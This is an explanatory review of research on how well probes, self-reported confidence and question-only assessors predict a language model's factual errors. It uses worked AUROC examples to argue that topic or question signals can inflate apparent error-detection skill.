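# Do language models predict their errors by judging the answer or by recognising risky topics?

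## Two ways a model could predict its own errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer some questions incorrectly. Researchers can predict many of these errors, better than chance, from the activity inside the network, the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or the confidence it states when asked. Any score that predicts errors in this way is an error signal. Researchers disagree about where the signal comes from. Most experiments on this question use openly available models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and short factual questions or mathematics problems.

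Suppose someone asks a model for the year of a minor fifteenth-century battle. The model answers 1437, but the right year is 1441, and a monitor attached to the model flags the answer as probably wrong. The monitor may have flagged it because 1437 fits badly with other facts the model has stored about that war. Or it may have flagged the answer regardless of the date, because it has learned from past results that the model usually gets questions about obscure battles wrong. In that case, it would have flagged 1441 just as readily.

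Language models make more errors on obscure subjects. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared language models with human players on Japanese quiz questions. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while human accuracy hardly changed. A monitor that could only recognise obscure subjects would probably catch a fair share of errors.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, gave two hypotheses about what a trained error predictor learns. It may assess whether an answer is correct given the question, or it may recognise topics that often have incorrect answers. They allowed that both could happen together. They illustrated the difference with a man who speaks only English and whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. He keeps a spreadsheet of how often she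 makes mistakes in each one. When she talks, he can recognise the language by its sound and look up her error rate to guess her chance of a mistake, without understanding a word. He could make better predictions by learning the languages, but that would take far more work.

### Getting a signal out of the network

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token and each layer it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta whose hidden states each hold 4,096 numbers. To predict errors from hidden states, researchers collect the model's answers to a large set of questions and give each answer a correctness label, right or wrong. Without changing the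 model, they then train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a probability that the answer is right.

The label records whether an answer matches an answer key, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the answer is true. Seo and colleagues describe datasets with incomplete keys. One key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer counts as an error, and a probe can learn to predict "errors" on questions of that type.

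Where researchers read the hidden state limits what a probe can detect. Kapoor and colleagues fed the network the question together with a proposed answer, so their probe could use the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before any answer existed. That state may well carry traces of the answer the model is about to give, but a probe that reads it produces only one score per question. If the model answers the same question five times and gives five different years, all five get the same score.

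Researchers can also get a probability from the model itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines two such probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model gives that a particular answer is correct. The researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. To train the model to predict it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the target.

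Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. They acknowledge in a footnote that the claim about P(IK) is subtle, since the model could be learning how hard the question is in general. They also credit Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, with an awkward case in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 and picks an integer at random. It will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be high even though it knows nothing relevant.

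Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score ranks answers. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) expresses it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks answers no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

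Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed rates, so about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should be right. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured P(True) for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 99 trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.92, but P(True) averaged 77.6% while the model was right 90.9% of the time. Conversely, a score that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

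### Topic, question and answer

An error signal can estimate any of three probabilities (the bar reads "given"):

- P(correct | topic): how often the model is right on questions about obscure battles.
- P(correct | question): how often it is right when asked for the year of this battle.
- P(correct | question, answer): how likely it is that 1437 is the right year.

A topic signal estimates only the first of these. A question signal varies between questions on the same topic but is the same for every answer to a given question. An answer signal varies between answers to the same question.

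The broader probabilities are averages of the narrower ones. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1441, in four attempts out of ten and a wrong year in the other six. For somebody who knows the history, P(correct | question, answer) is 1 for 1441 and 0 for every other year. The average of those values, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is P(correct | question), here 0.4. The average of P(correct | question) over all the questions about obscure battles is P(correct | topic). Estimates of all three can therefore be perfectly calibrated at once. They differ in how finely they divide the cases, which a calibration test doesn't measure.

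Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguished uncertainty about a question from confidence in an answer. They wrote uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the input x, and confidence as C(x, s), which also depends on the response s. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) gives these as the usual forms. Lin and colleagues objected that earlier work sometimes used U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct. In their experiments, C(x, s) predicted this more reliably.

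For some purposes, U(x) is the right thing to estimate. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates whether a model can answer a question before the model generates any tokens. It defines what the model can answer by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each question has only one answer. Such data alone cannot show whether a score depends on the question or on the answer. Separating the two requires removing the answer, swapping it for another, or sampling several answers to the same question.

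Even within these three levels, a score can track different things. The crudest is a topic's failure rate. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can do well by recognising history questions. Seo and colleagues call this the domain shortcut. In ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B's success rate was skewed towards 0 or 1 depending on the domain, which makes the shortcut very useful there.

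Within history, some questions are harder than others for nearly every model. For example, the year of a minor battle is harder than the year of Waterloo. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of similar size and found that, on average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe can be trained to predict this shared difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states to predict a difficulty score for each problem, and for one set of competition problems the score came from human success rates. Such a score doesn't depend on which problems the probed model gets right.

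Models also differ in what they know about an item. One model's training data may have included a local history that mentions the battle, while another's may not. A record of errors does not separate this knowledge from difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that a single model's errors are likely to mix an item's difficulty with that model's own weaknesses. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tried to remove the effect of difficulty by comparing only attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. The confidence that models stated in words still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models, so general difficulty was not the whole signal there. The rest could be knowledge of the item, an assessment of the attempt, or both.

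The wording of an answer can also change a score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model may give an answer low probability because the phrasing is unusual, or because many phrasings of the same idea share the probability. "1437", "in 1437" and "the spring of 1437" may get very different scores. A score built on such probabilities changes with the answer, so it counts as an answer signal, but it may have little to do with whether the date is right. To track the truth of the answer, a score has to be lower for 1437 than for 1441, however the model phrases them.

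### Who could compute the signal

What a signal is about is separate from who could produce it, so a model that judges its answer is not necessarily looking inward. A historian with a reference book can check the year 1437, and so can a second language model with better recall. Each is an external predictor, meaning a system that predicts the model's errors without using its hidden states, and each produces an answer signal.

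Privileged knowledge is information about a model's correctness that is in its own hidden states and that no outside system can recover. Ashuach and colleagues give the success of memory retrieval as an example of what might qualify. By the end of the question, the network may already have failed to retrieve any fact about the battle. A probe that detected this failure would be using something private, but its score would be the same for 1437 and 1441. Privileged knowledge can thus exist without any assessment of the answer. With the battle as the example, the combinations are these:

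| The signal is about | An outsider could compute it from | Only the model's hidden states might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | A record of graded answers on obscure battles | Very little, since graded answers give the same rate |
| The question | The obscurity of this battle, judged from the text | Whether the network retrieved a fact about this battle |
| The answer | A reference book, or another model's memory | Whether 1437 came from a stored fact or from a plausible guess |

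Published studies do not all draw the same distinction. Kapoor and colleagues' two hypotheses separate topic from answer. Seo and colleagues separate question-side information, such as domain and question format, from model-side information, such as whether the model has the fact it needs. They keep the answer out of the predictor's input because, they argue, a predictor that sees the answer may be doing reading comprehension. A finding that model-side information contributes little is therefore not direct evidence about whether a model can assess a date it has just written. Evidence that a model does assess the date would not settle whether an outsider could do it equally well.

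An experiment can only show that a model's information is privileged relative to the outsiders tested, and a stronger outsider might recover what a weaker one missed. Models often fail on the same questions, so Ashuach and colleagues also ran the comparison on a disagreement subset, the questions that one of two models answers correctly and the other incorrectly.

### A worked example with two topics

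A monitor could predict some of a model's errors from the topic alone. Suppose the model answers 100 questions on each of two topics, getting 90 right on the safe topic and 30 right on the risky one. The monitor gives every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy on that topic, so each answer on the safe topic scores 0.9 and each answer on the risky topic scores 0.3.

Calibration is perfect. Of the answers that score 0.9, exactly 90% are right, and of those that score 0.3, exactly 30% are.

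AUROC is based on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. With 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 such pairs.

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe topic | Risky topic | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 1 | 6,300 |
| Safe topic | Safe topic | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ (tie) | 450 |
| Risky topic | Risky topic | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | ½ (tie) | 1,050 |
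| Risky topic | Safe topic | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 7,800, so the overall AUROC is 7,800 / 9,600 = 0.8125, or about 0.81. Within each topic, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The overall score would look respectable in a published table even though the monitor cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either topic.

Bulut gives a general rule for questions that also applies to topics. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC for pairs within one group and the AUROC for pairs across two groups, each weighted by its share of all pairs. Here 3,000 of the 9,600 pairs are within a topic, and their AUROC is 0.5. The other 6,600 are across topics, and their AUROC is 6,300 / 6,600, or about 0.955, so all the apparent skill comes from these pairs.

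*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) deliberately uses the same construction as a diagnostic for AI agents that work through tasks in steps. It replaces the confidence at each step with the average for the whole task. Comparisons between steps of the same task then become ties, which score one half, so the test measures only the difficulty of the task.

Pooling can even reverse the order of two monitors. Suppose a second monitor assesses the answers, imperfectly. Within each topic, it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time. Its scores for correct answers have the same distribution on both topics, as do its scores for wrong ones, so it ranks pairs from different topics equally well and its pooled AUROC is also 0.70. That is lower than the first monitor's 0.81, even though only the second monitor can pick out errors within a topic. *Estimating Uncertainty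 of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals on mixed data and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

A question signal cannot distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, just as a topic signal cannot distinguish them within one subject. Its within-question discrimination, meaning how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question, is always one half. This barely affects the pooled figure, because in the settings that *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured, an average of 99.05% of correct–wrong pairs came from different questions.

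### What goes wrong in use

Suppose the operator of the two-topic monitor flags every answer that scores below 0.5. The monitor flags all 100 answers on the risky topic, including 30 correct ones. It catches 70 of the 80 errors but misses all ten on the safe topic. Those ten are arguably the dangerous ones, since users have the least reason to double-check them. Moving the threshold does not help, because the only alternatives are to flag everything or nothing.

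A monitor that only recognises risky topics is good enough for some jobs. An operator can use it to send risky questions to a human expert, or to a model with a search engine, before the model generates an answer. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same question, such as 1437 and 1441.

The monitor's performance also depends on the mix of questions. If the accuracies stay at 90% and 30% but users ask 20 questions on the safe topic and 180 on the risky one, the model gives 72 correct answers (18 and 54) and 128 wrong ones (2 and 126). Most pairs of a correct and a wrong answer now lie inside the risky topic, where the monitor gives both answers the same score. The AUROC therefore falls from 0.81 to 0.62, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. The scores remain calibrated, but only because the accuracy within each topic is the same as before. If users of the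 risky topic start to ask mostly about famous battles and the model gets 80% of those right, a score of 0.3 is far too low.

A monitor that predicts errors by recognising risky topics can't do so for a subject absent from its training data. Seo and colleagues found that probes performed worse on domains that their training questions had not covered, as one would expect if the probes had partly learned which subjects the model tends to get wrong.

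## Predicting errors from the text of the question

Researchers can estimate how many errors a monitor could catch without judging answers by building one that is unable to judge them. They take a system that stores few facts about the world and train it on the text of each question and a record of whether the target model got it right. The system never receives the target's answer or hidden states, and it stores too little history to check an answer such as the year of a minor battle. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.8, then a monitor can reach that score on those questions without judging answers.

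A probe on the target's hidden states that also scores 0.8 might use the same cues, or it might catch different errors in some other way. The question-only result doesn't show which, but it means the probe's score is no longer evidence that the model assesses its answers, since a simpler mechanism would produce the same score.

The cues in a question's text can be very crude. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model wrote a program, whether the program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, so the study also tested hidden states with the linear effect of length removed. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, trained a simple classifier on surface features of the question's text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o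 on general-knowledge questions to 0.66 for Google's Gemini Flash on legal ones. On the same legal questions, Gemini Flash's own yes-or-no confidence, averaged over 20 samples, scored 0.47.

### Shortcuts in the question

Seo and colleagues describe three properties of question datasets that let a predictor do well with no information about the model.

Some datasets have incomplete answer keys. One accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. Another, SimpleQuestions, asks for a TV action show and accepts only "Genji Tsushin Agedama", so almost any model will be marked wrong, however much it knows about television. The trivia dataset Mintaka avoids the problem by adding details until only one answer fits. One of its questions asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also studied film at New York University.

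Datasets also allow the domain shortcut, in which a predictor judges an answer by its topic. If the model is weak on history, the predictor will flag answers about Abraham Lincoln as likely errors, even if the model knows a lot about him.

The format of a question also helps predict errors, because a model can answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time by guessing. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 55% of questions whose answer was a named entity and 40% of those whose answer was a number.

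Seo and colleagues list further shortcuts, such as recognising questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and expect that others remain undiscovered. Because they couldn't remove shortcuts they hadn't found, they tried to measure the total effect of all of them.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect, uses a sentence encoder called sBERT, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than Llama-3-8B. Llama answers all the questions, and the researchers grade its answers. They then train a classifier to predict the grades from sBERT's numbers for each question. The Approximate Question-side Effect is the classifier's AUROC on new questions.

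They also train a probe on Llama's hidden state at the point where its answer is about to begin. To estimate how much the probe owes to information about the model, they subtract:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the encoder's classifier

The encoder's classifier scored 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the other five datasets. Earlier studies reported AUROCs above 0.80 for predictors on some of these datasets, and Seo and colleagues argue that much of this success may have come from the questions.

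The paper also reports accuracy, which can mislead. On SimpleQuestions the encoder's classifier was right 82% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right 80% of the time, because Llama failed so many of the questions. Measured by AUROC, always predicting failure would score no better than chance.

### Controlling for domain and format

ParaRel has 31 domains. In the original version, the training and test questions come from the same 15 domains. To control for domain, Seo and colleagues kept the training questions and tested on the other 16 domains. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, so most of its success had come from patterns specific to the domains in its training data. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.89 to 0.70. Results for Llama-3-70B were similar, with the encoder falling from 0.86 to 0.53 and the probe from 0.90 to 0.69.

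The control doesn't isolate the effect of domain information, because new domains also bring new entities and wording. Anything a classifier has learned may transfer badly to them, whether or not it is a shortcut. The encoder's 0.58 therefore measures how much of its skill carried over, and the new questions may contain other clues that the encoder had no chance to learn.

Seo and colleagues also tested a score based on Llama's output probabilities. They averaged the probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token of the answer, using the training data to choose how many candidates to include. With an ordinary prompt, its performance on ParaRel fell from 0.71 to 0.60 under the domain control. When they told the model to answer in one word, it rose from 0.69 to 0.73.

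They use the question "Please give me an explanation about 'Breaking Dawn'" to explain the effect of the instruction. With an ordinary prompt, the model tends to begin by repeating the title, so the first token is highly probable whether or not the model knows the book. With the one-word instruction, its top candidate was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the name of the series. The probability of that token depends more on whether the model can retrieve something about the book.

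The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B before and after each control. The gap is the probe's AUROC minus the encoder's, calculated before rounding.

| Dataset and control | Encoder | Probe | Gap | One-word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
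| Mintaka, fewer formats and new domains | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

(HotpotQA's comparison questions offer a choice between two options or between yes and no. Explain asks for a description of a named person, place or thing.)

Two of the gaps differ from the published ones because the paper gives inconsistent baselines. For the original HotpotQA, its overview of all the datasets lists the encoder's AUROC as 0.701, but its comparison of original and controlled versions lists 0.684. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the encoder's result on a different dataset, HaluEval, as do two other numbers in the same column. Using 0.701 instead of 0.684 reduces the gap from the published 0.122 to 0.104.

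The published gap for the original Mintaka is 0.085, which implies a baseline of 0.686, but the paper reports the encoder's AUROC as 0.667 throughout. Using 0.667 makes the gap 0.104. Seo and colleagues concluded that gaps grow when the shortcuts are removed. After these corrections, the gap clearly grows on ParaRel and HotpotQA, barely grows on Mintaka and does not grow on Explain.

The one-word score changed by no more than about 0.04 on any dataset, while the probe lost up to 0.18. A likely reason is that the one-word score involves almost no training on past errors, so it has few learned associations between topic and failure to lose when the topics change. Seo and colleagues suggest that a single number has little room for information about the question. This explanation is less likely, because a single number can hold a topic's failure rate. The two-topic monitor's score of 0.9 or 0.3,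 for example, contained nothing but the topic. The one-word score can still be lower on obscure subjects. It depends only on the probabilities before the first token of the answer, so it is at most a question signal.

### Why the subtraction can mislead

The subtraction treats the probe's AUROC as the sum of a question-side part and a model-side part, but AUROCs don't generally add up like this. Suppose the hidden state contains a retrieval flag, which is on when the network has found a stored fact. In every topic, the flag is on for 80% of the questions the model answers correctly and 20% of those it gets wrong. By itself, the flag has an AUROC of 0.80.

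Now take the safe and risky topics from the earlier example, where the model gets 90 and 30 questions out of 100 right. The topic alone has an AUROC of 0.8125. A predictor that uses both the topic and the flag can sort the questions into four groups:

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe topic, flag on | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Safe topic, flag off | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Risky topic, flag on | 24 | 14 | 63% |
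| Risky topic, flag off | 6 | 56 | 10% |

Ranking the groups in this order scores 8,700 of the 9,600 possible points, an AUROC of about 0.906. The topic alone gives 0.8125, so the flag adds about 0.09.

Suppose instead that the model gets 60 out of 100 right on both topics. The topic now has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the predictor that combines topic and flag has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the flag alone. Subtracting the topic's AUROC from the combined predictor's now leaves 0.30. The flag is as informative as before, but its measured contribution has more than tripled because the topic no longer helps.

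The same thing could have happened on ParaRel, where Seo and colleagues take the larger gap after the domain control as a sign that the probe made more use of model-side information. The gap could have grown even if the probe used that information exactly as before. The small gap of 0.06 on the original version also doesn't mean that the hidden states contain little information about the model. If the flag were on for every safe question and off for every risky one, the flag and the topic would each score 0.8125, alone or together. The gap would then be zero, even though the flag predicts errors as well as the topic does.

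Seo and colleagues present their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which they could join. The subtraction uses only one order, with the question first, so the question gets the credit for everything the two have in common. In the 90-and-30 example, the flag adds 0.30 to chance if it comes first and 0.09 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 0.20.

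The encoder and the probe also have different inputs. If Llama's hidden state represents the question in more detail than the encoder does, the subtraction counts the extra detail as information about the model. Training one predictor on both inputs is a fairer test of what the hidden states add. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained on surface features, on hidden states and on both. It studied models that run their input through the same layers repeatedly. On a set of questions built to test the role of difficulty, question features predicted errors across questions about as well as the hidden states did.

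None of this affects the encoder's AUROC, because that figure involves no subtraction. The encoder, a classifier with no access to Llama, reached 0.83 on the original ParaRel.

### What the encoder may have learned

Seo and colleagues assume that the encoder is too small to hold much of Llama's knowledge, and that its score therefore reflects only simple properties such as domain and format. Their results on Explain give some reason to doubt this. Every Explain question is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, such as Simone Biles or Winston Churchill. Since only the name varies, the encoder's AUROC of 0.69 must come from the names.

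The classifier still scored 0.62 when the researchers trained it on names from books, films, music and sport and tested it on names from history, geography, politics and video games. A name often reveals its domain, as Simone Biles suggests sport, but some of what the classifier learned from the names also applied to quite different domains.

The classifier may have relied on how famous the subject of the question was. Sentence encoders learn from large collections of text, in which Churchill's name appears far more often than a minor general's, so the numbers an encoder produces for a name could well reflect how common it is. Llama's training text probably also contains more about Churchill, so a classifier could predict Llama's success from the name's frequency without storing any facts about him. The classifier could also have used the length of the name, or whether it belongs to a person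 or a place. Seo and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. Somebody could test for fame by giving the classifier a direct measure of it, such as the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, and checking how much the encoder then improves its predictions.

If the encoder does track fame, the Approximate Question-side Effect would be partly a question signal, not just a topic signal, because it would include differences within a topic, such as that between Waterloo and a forgotten skirmish. This still requires no judgement of an answer, but it would overlap with what a probe might detect inside the model. A model trained on few mentions of a battle is also likely to fail to retrieve its date. The subtraction would attribute that overlap to the question, even if the probe had detected the failed retrieval directly.

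### Assessors

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have built question-only predictors, called assessors, for other reasons. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts the scores of another system. The simplest assessor is a classifier that predicts a model's success from features of the question.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). For each of 15 language models, they built three assessors to predict which of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks the model would answer correctly. The first averaged the question's word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers representing individual words, so it ignored word order. The second was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The third used 19 ratings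 of each question, such as how much logical reasoning it needs, how unusual it is and how easy its answer is to guess.

The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. For the last two columns, the researchers kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data.

| Input to the assessor | Same tasks as in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
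|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Ratings of the question | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

Averaged word vectors capture little more than a question's topic and phrasing, yet an assessor using them scored 0.805 on familiar tasks. Some of that score probably comes from pooling the 20 benchmarks, as in the two-topic example. The benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, so an assessor can raise its score just by recognising which one a question comes from. On new benchmarks the same assessor did slightly worse than chance. It scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, so the associations it had learned were wrong more often than right. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used assessors built on text embeddings (lists of numbers like the encoder's) as a baseline for hidden-state probes. This comparison matters most on datasets that neither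 the assessors nor the probes were trained on.

Assessors do much worse when all the questions come from one benchmark. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tried 12 kinds of assessor on each of 41 language models, using MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Most of the 492 combinations had an AUROC close to chance, and only a few came near 0.7. None of the four ways of turning the text into numbers was consistently better than the others, even though one used a modern embedding model from OpenAI. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference between them can't be attributed to pooling alone. Still, it is a reason to consider how varied a dataset is when interpreting an AUROC of 0.8.

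The assessor that used ratings held up best on new benchmarks, but it depends on a system that stores many facts. In the version that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, the ratings came from GPT-4o, which may well be able to answer many of the questions it rated. The assessor is therefore closer to a larger language model acting as an external predictor than to a sentence encoder. Even so, the ratings describe only the questions and are the same for all 15 models. The assessor reached 0.84 on familiar tasks without any information about the answer a model gave.

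## Removing or replacing the answer

The encoders and assessors in the previous section never receive an answer. To find out how much a predictor gains from the answer, researchers compare a version that receives the model's real answer with an otherwise identical version that receives no answer or a different one. The skill lost without the real answer depended on that answer, while the remaining skill comes from a topic or question signal.

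If researchers train a predictor with answers and remove them only for the test, the predictor may do badly just because its input no longer resembles its training data.

### The first tests of P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues measured one probability with an answer shown, P(True), and another without, P(IK), in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Because they obtained the two probabilities in different ways, subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of the answer, but each result is informative on its own.

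They first tested P(True) on existing multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option, and the largest model estimated the probability that the answer was true. Its estimates were well calibrated, except for some overconfidence near 0 and 1. A signal based only on the question could not have produced this result, because it would give both versions the same score. Since exactly one version is right, the only calibrated score would be 50%.

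The models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it judges valid. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

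To measure P(IK), the researchers added a small output called a value head to the network and trained the two together on trivia questions. They read the score at the last token of the question. For the AUROCs below, they counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half its attempts.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
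| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (Lambada) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well without any data on which ones the model fails, so it can't have relied on learned failure rates by topic. It may still have relied on how hard the problems looked, since problems with longer numbers are probably harder. Its probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On story completion, for example, it gave low scores to almost everything.

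Kadavath and colleagues also asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, with and without a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) was 18% without the article and 78% with it. The topic was the same both times, so a topic signal would not have changed. Across TriviaQA, shorter articles raised P(IK) more than longer ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find. P(IK) was still a question signal, with the article as part of the question, and an outsider who read the article could have made the same adjustment.

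The researchers added hints to the school mathematics problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution. They also tried bad hints, which were the model's own worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Giving a bad hint comes close to replacing the answer, because a full solution contains one. P(IK) was lower after bad hints than after good ones, although the bad hints partly fooled the model. Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK). P(IK) therefore depended on what the hint contained, not just on whether there was one.

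### Keeping the label and changing the answer

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether error predictors assess answers or recognise topics with many errors. Their best predictor was a language model fine-tuned on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters to a network and leaves the original ones unchanged. The predictor learned to judge whether an answer was correct from the question and the answer.

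The experiment kept every correctness label but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option. If the model had correctly dated the battle to 1441, the altered example might show 1452 and still carry the label "correct". Since every answer in the altered data was wrong, only the question, not the truth of the answer, could explain why some examples were labelled "correct" and others "incorrect".

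The predictor trained on the altered data performed about as well as a probe on the original network's hidden states, but significantly worse than the same predictor trained on the real answers. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that a predictor can do moderately well by linking the content of questions to error rates, but that this can't fully explain what their best predictor learned.

The probe's input included the real answer, yet the probe did no better than a predictor that could learn only from questions. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the probe. Equal scores can come from different mechanisms, but these results give little reason to think that this probe assessed the answers. Real answers did give an advantage to the predictor whose training also changed the network.

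The size of that advantage is uncertain for two reasons. Both predictors were probably tested on real answers, which would have been unfamiliar input for the one trained on swapped answers. The real answers were also in the model's own wording, unlike the swapped options, so a predictor could have learned from them that certain phrasings go with errors.

### Separating the answer from its wording

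*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested the answer and its wording separately. Models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, in free-text responses averaging 198 tokens. A judge model with the answer key graded the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to output "yes" or "no" for whether a response was correct, and used its probability of "yes" as the score.

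They trained separate predictors for three conditions. The answerless predictor received only the question, the answer-only predictor also received the letter of the chosen option, and the full predictor received the whole response. In each condition, they trained one version on one model's record and another on the records of eight models. The table shows how well each version predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

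| Input | Trained on one model: accuracy, AUROC | Trained on eight models: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4%, 0.735 | 72.0%, 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5%, 0.810 | 78.9%, 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2%, 0.857 | 82.0%, 0.890 |

Predictors that don't see the answer still have between two-thirds and three-quarters of the full predictors' AUROC margin over chance. Of these, the one trained on eight models did better than the one trained on Llama alone, as expected if models tend to fail on the same questions.

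Adding the answer letter raised accuracy by about 4 points for the predictor trained on one model and 7 points for the one trained on eight. Xiao and colleagues took the larger gain as a sign that ways of applying knowledge to answers carry over well between models. But AUROC rose by almost the same amount for both predictors, 0.075 and 0.071, so it doesn't support this comparison.

The amount of training also affects the comparison. When the researchers trained the full single-model predictor until it stopped improving, its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.2%, about what the eight-model predictor had reached in the shorter run. The eight-model predictor reached 84.5% when trained the same way, so it was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

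A letter such as "B" gives very little information about correctness to a predictor with no knowledge of the subject. The predictor might use a tendency in Llama to choose one letter when unsure, but otherwise it needs at least partial knowledge of which option is right. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute the gain from the letter to the predictor's own knowledge. The gain is an answer signal, but because it depends on Qwen3-8B's knowledge, it is not evidence that Llama had assessed its own answer.

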